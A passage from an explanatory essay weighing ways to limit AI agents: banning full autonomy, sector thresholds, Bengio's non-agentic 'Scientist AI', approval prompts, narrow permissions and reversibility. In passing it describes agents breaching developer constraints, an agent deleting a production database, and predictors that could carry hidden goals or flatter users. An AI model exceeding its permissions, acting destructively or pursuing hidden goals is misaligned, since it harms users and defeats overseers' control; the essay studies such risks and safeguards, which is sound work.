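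This is a reasonable answer, because laws can change incentives. Even Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### Forbidding only full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, would forbid only the top level of a five-level scale.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
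|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools can do |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy to weigh against this risk. They compare the risk to a false alarm in 1980,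 when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the mistake was discovered only because people cross-checked different warning systems.

Enforcing the ban would require a way to verify that an agent stays within its limits and can't override them. Mitchell and colleagues call for research to develop such methods and reliable ways for people to override an agent.

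How much a ban would rule out depends on what counts as a constraint. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, so a strict reading would ban some of the most popular agents. A looser reading would allow a coding agent that ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no access to live systems, so the ban would mostly limit agents' permissions.

The proposal would not prevent many ordinary accidents. It allows multi-step agents like the one that booked the trip to Lisbon, which needed only a browser, an email account and a card. Such an agent could still pay for the wrong flight and cancel a dentist appointment.

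### Barring agents from some sectors

As another way to limit AI, Chan and colleagues suggest that society could agree on a threshold of agency and bar systems above it from consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Those systems could still book trips or write software.

A regulator would need a way to measure agency. Chan and colleagues propose developing metrics based on their four properties, and point to existing tests of planning and goal-directedness as a start. They also cite Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", which would examine each system before use, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Limits on computing power could slow the growth of agency in the meantime, but tracking who uses how much would create serious privacy risks.

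Measuring agency would be difficult because it depends on how a company sets up a system as well as on the model. The same model can advise a bank's staff or move the bank's money. A regulator would therefore have to examine each installation, and re-examine it whenever someone added a tool or removed an approval step. Companies could also manipulate the measurement. For example, a hospital could bring its scheduling agent under the threshold by adding an approval button, even if the nurse in charge pressed it every time.

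The threshold would also miss harmful systems with little agency. RealPage's software mostly recommended rents, so it would probably have scored below it, even if housing had been on the list.

The main drawback of keeping AI advisory would be losing useful work that agents could do. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a tool that classifies medical scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient. An agent that also compiled the reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions could give her time for many more patients. A strict limit on AI autonomy in health care would allow the tool but forbid the agent.

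### An AI that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Instead of restricting the current kind of AI, it proposes building a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence, have very limited ability to act, and have no goals. This goes further than keeping today's chatbots as advisers. A chatbot can't do much by itself, but developers have trained it to imitate people and win their approval, so its answers may serve a goal other than accuracy.

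A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, the ideal estimate is an average over all the theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Here *D* is the data, *T* is a theory, and P(*T* | *D*) is how credible the theory is given the data. Theories that fit the data well and are simple to state are more credible. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally credible, and one implies a 40% chance of serious harm while the other implies none. Averaging the two gives an estimate of 20%. A system trained in the usual way might settle on the second theory and report no danger.

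The training data would also distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". The system could then learn from what people write without adopting their opinions or aims.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such a system is unlikely to develop hidden goals. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Only a tiny share of possible predictors would do this. Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so nothing steers it towards becoming one of them.

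As a rough illustration, suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly clears each of ten steps, and it makes that mistake 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of clearing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a hidden goal could produce all ten mistakes at once, so the argument depends heavily on training that creates no such goal.

A gap in the data could also produce all ten mistakes, for instance if nobody had documented the hazard. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case because they measure safety against what the data support, which may differ from the truth. They also exclude deliberate misuse. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio founded, describes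 the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

The proposal would still allow some agents. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow ones, such as a system that only drives a car, might be safe enough. They would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action could cause and blocks it if the risk is too high. The main drawback is the expense. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a system to compete with the leading models would take billions. Critics therefore worry that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

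Bengio's proposed non-agentic AI may not stay a tool either. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do next and then does it. By April 2026, Bengio was working on an agentic version. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that he believes the same mathematics can make one safe. If he is right, the result could be much safer than current agents. But his work on it also supports Gwern's prediction, since the best-known plan for a non-agentic AI now includes an agent.

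### Limits on single actions

Users have options between giving an agent every permission and not using one at all. Shavit and colleagues imagined an agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients, and identified four parties who could have prevented it. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The company running the agent could have required approval before the agent acted. The user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a person's consent.

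In a 2023 paper, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, including testing whether an agent suits its task, restricting what it can do, monitoring it automatically and making sure someone can interrupt it. They hoped these would help form a minimum standard that developers, companies and users would all have to meet.

There is still no common baseline for when AI agents should ask for human approval. The EU's human oversight duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, so companies largely set their own defaults. For example, OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before consequential actions, while Claude Code now skips most approval prompts by default on several plans.

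Four kinds of partial limit address different problems.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions unrelated to the task, even when nobody is watching | The agent misuses access that the task requires | Setting them up, and tasks that stall without access |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Leaked data, sent messages and unnoticed mistakes | Storage and delays |
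| Approval for high-stakes steps | Serious mistakes that a reviewer can recognise | Harmful steps that look routine | The reviewer's attention |
| Designs that make users take part | Some loss of understanding and skill | Mistakes beyond the user's knowledge | Time and convenience |

Permissions and reversibility should usually come first because they don't depend on a person staying alert at the right moment. They also make approval more manageable. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its models' actions were irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, a person would review about eight of every 1,000. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with a full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per review. At that rate, eight approvals would take about five minutes, compared with nearly 11 hours for all 1,000.

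Companies can reduce the number further by making more actions reversible. Railway did this after the PocketOS deletion by extending its dashboard's undo period to its API. But many small reversible actions can still add up to serious harm if nobody notices them, as when rents rise by a few dollars a month.

Researchers have measured the effect of approval more directly than the effect of permissions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved some unsafe requests even with the best screen. The case for narrow permissions rests more on incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, which a narrower token would have stopped. It's clear how such limits prevent harm, but harder to estimate how much they prevent in practice.

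In the website experiment, students who had to write the code themselves understood it better but met fewer of the game's requirements. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could write more readable code, leave some parts for the user and discourage users from simply pasting in the task. Since students preferred the ordinary agent, a company that adopted these ideas might lose customers to one that didn't.

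### When a person in the middle changes little

The strongest reason to doubt that advisory AI would be safe is that advice already causes many of the same harms. Students have learned less with chatbots that only answered questions, and people have accepted wrong answers that they could have rejected. Gwern adds that so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps change the traffic they are supposed to describe. The apps largely determine where these drivers go, even though the drivers make every turn themselves.

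A person can even make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the computer but still helped their team win by choosing among its suggestions. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents. But better machines make human error a larger share of the accidents that remain, and that share doesn't count the accidents pilots prevent.

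Even an honest prediction can influence events. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote. One of their remedies is to ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where its forecast had no effect. The AI then couldn't make its forecast come true by publishing it. Real voters could still read the forecast and change their minds, so Bengio and colleagues would also have a guardrail withhold some answers.

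The case for keeping AI advisory is good where the harm comes from speed or from an action that nobody can undo. Even an inattentive person takes longer than nine seconds to read a suggestion, find the right screen and delete a database, and may notice something wrong before finishing. People also differ in how they respond to the same advice. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a shared warning led the agents to crowd onto one road while people tended to take the other.

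Keeping AI advisory by banning autonomous action would not prevent the harm to learning and shared knowledge, which comes from people no longer thinking for themselves. Someone who asks a perfectly honest Scientist AI for every answer may learn as little as someone who asks an ordinary chatbot. Capping the accuracy of AI advice, as Acemoglu and colleagues considered, would address this loss of thinking, though it would have serious drawbacks.

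### What people would give up

An advisory tool can't replace an agent when the benefit is that a person doesn't have to act. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that guides a blind person through busy staircases and a robot that defuses bombs. Written instructions for defusing a bomb are much less useful than the robot, because someone still has to go near the bomb. Shavit and colleagues add that an agent can let one person do far more than they could alone, including tasks they lack the skills for.

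Most supporters of limits don't propose giving up all the benefits of agents. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave people some control. Bengio and colleagues argue that science can get much of the benefit without agents, since a system that predicts the results of possible experiments can help researchers choose the best one to run. This is plausible for research, where understanding is often the goal, but less convincing for errands, because a traveller who gets a prediction about flights still has to book one.

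Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a possible harm is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is. This supports strict limits on highly capable agents that can do almost any task, because their failures could be irreversible. It gives much less support to a ban on ordinary agents with narrow permissions. For example, if a shopping agent has a card with a £500 limit and buys only from shops that accept returns, its user can usually lose no more than £500 and can send back unwanted purchases.
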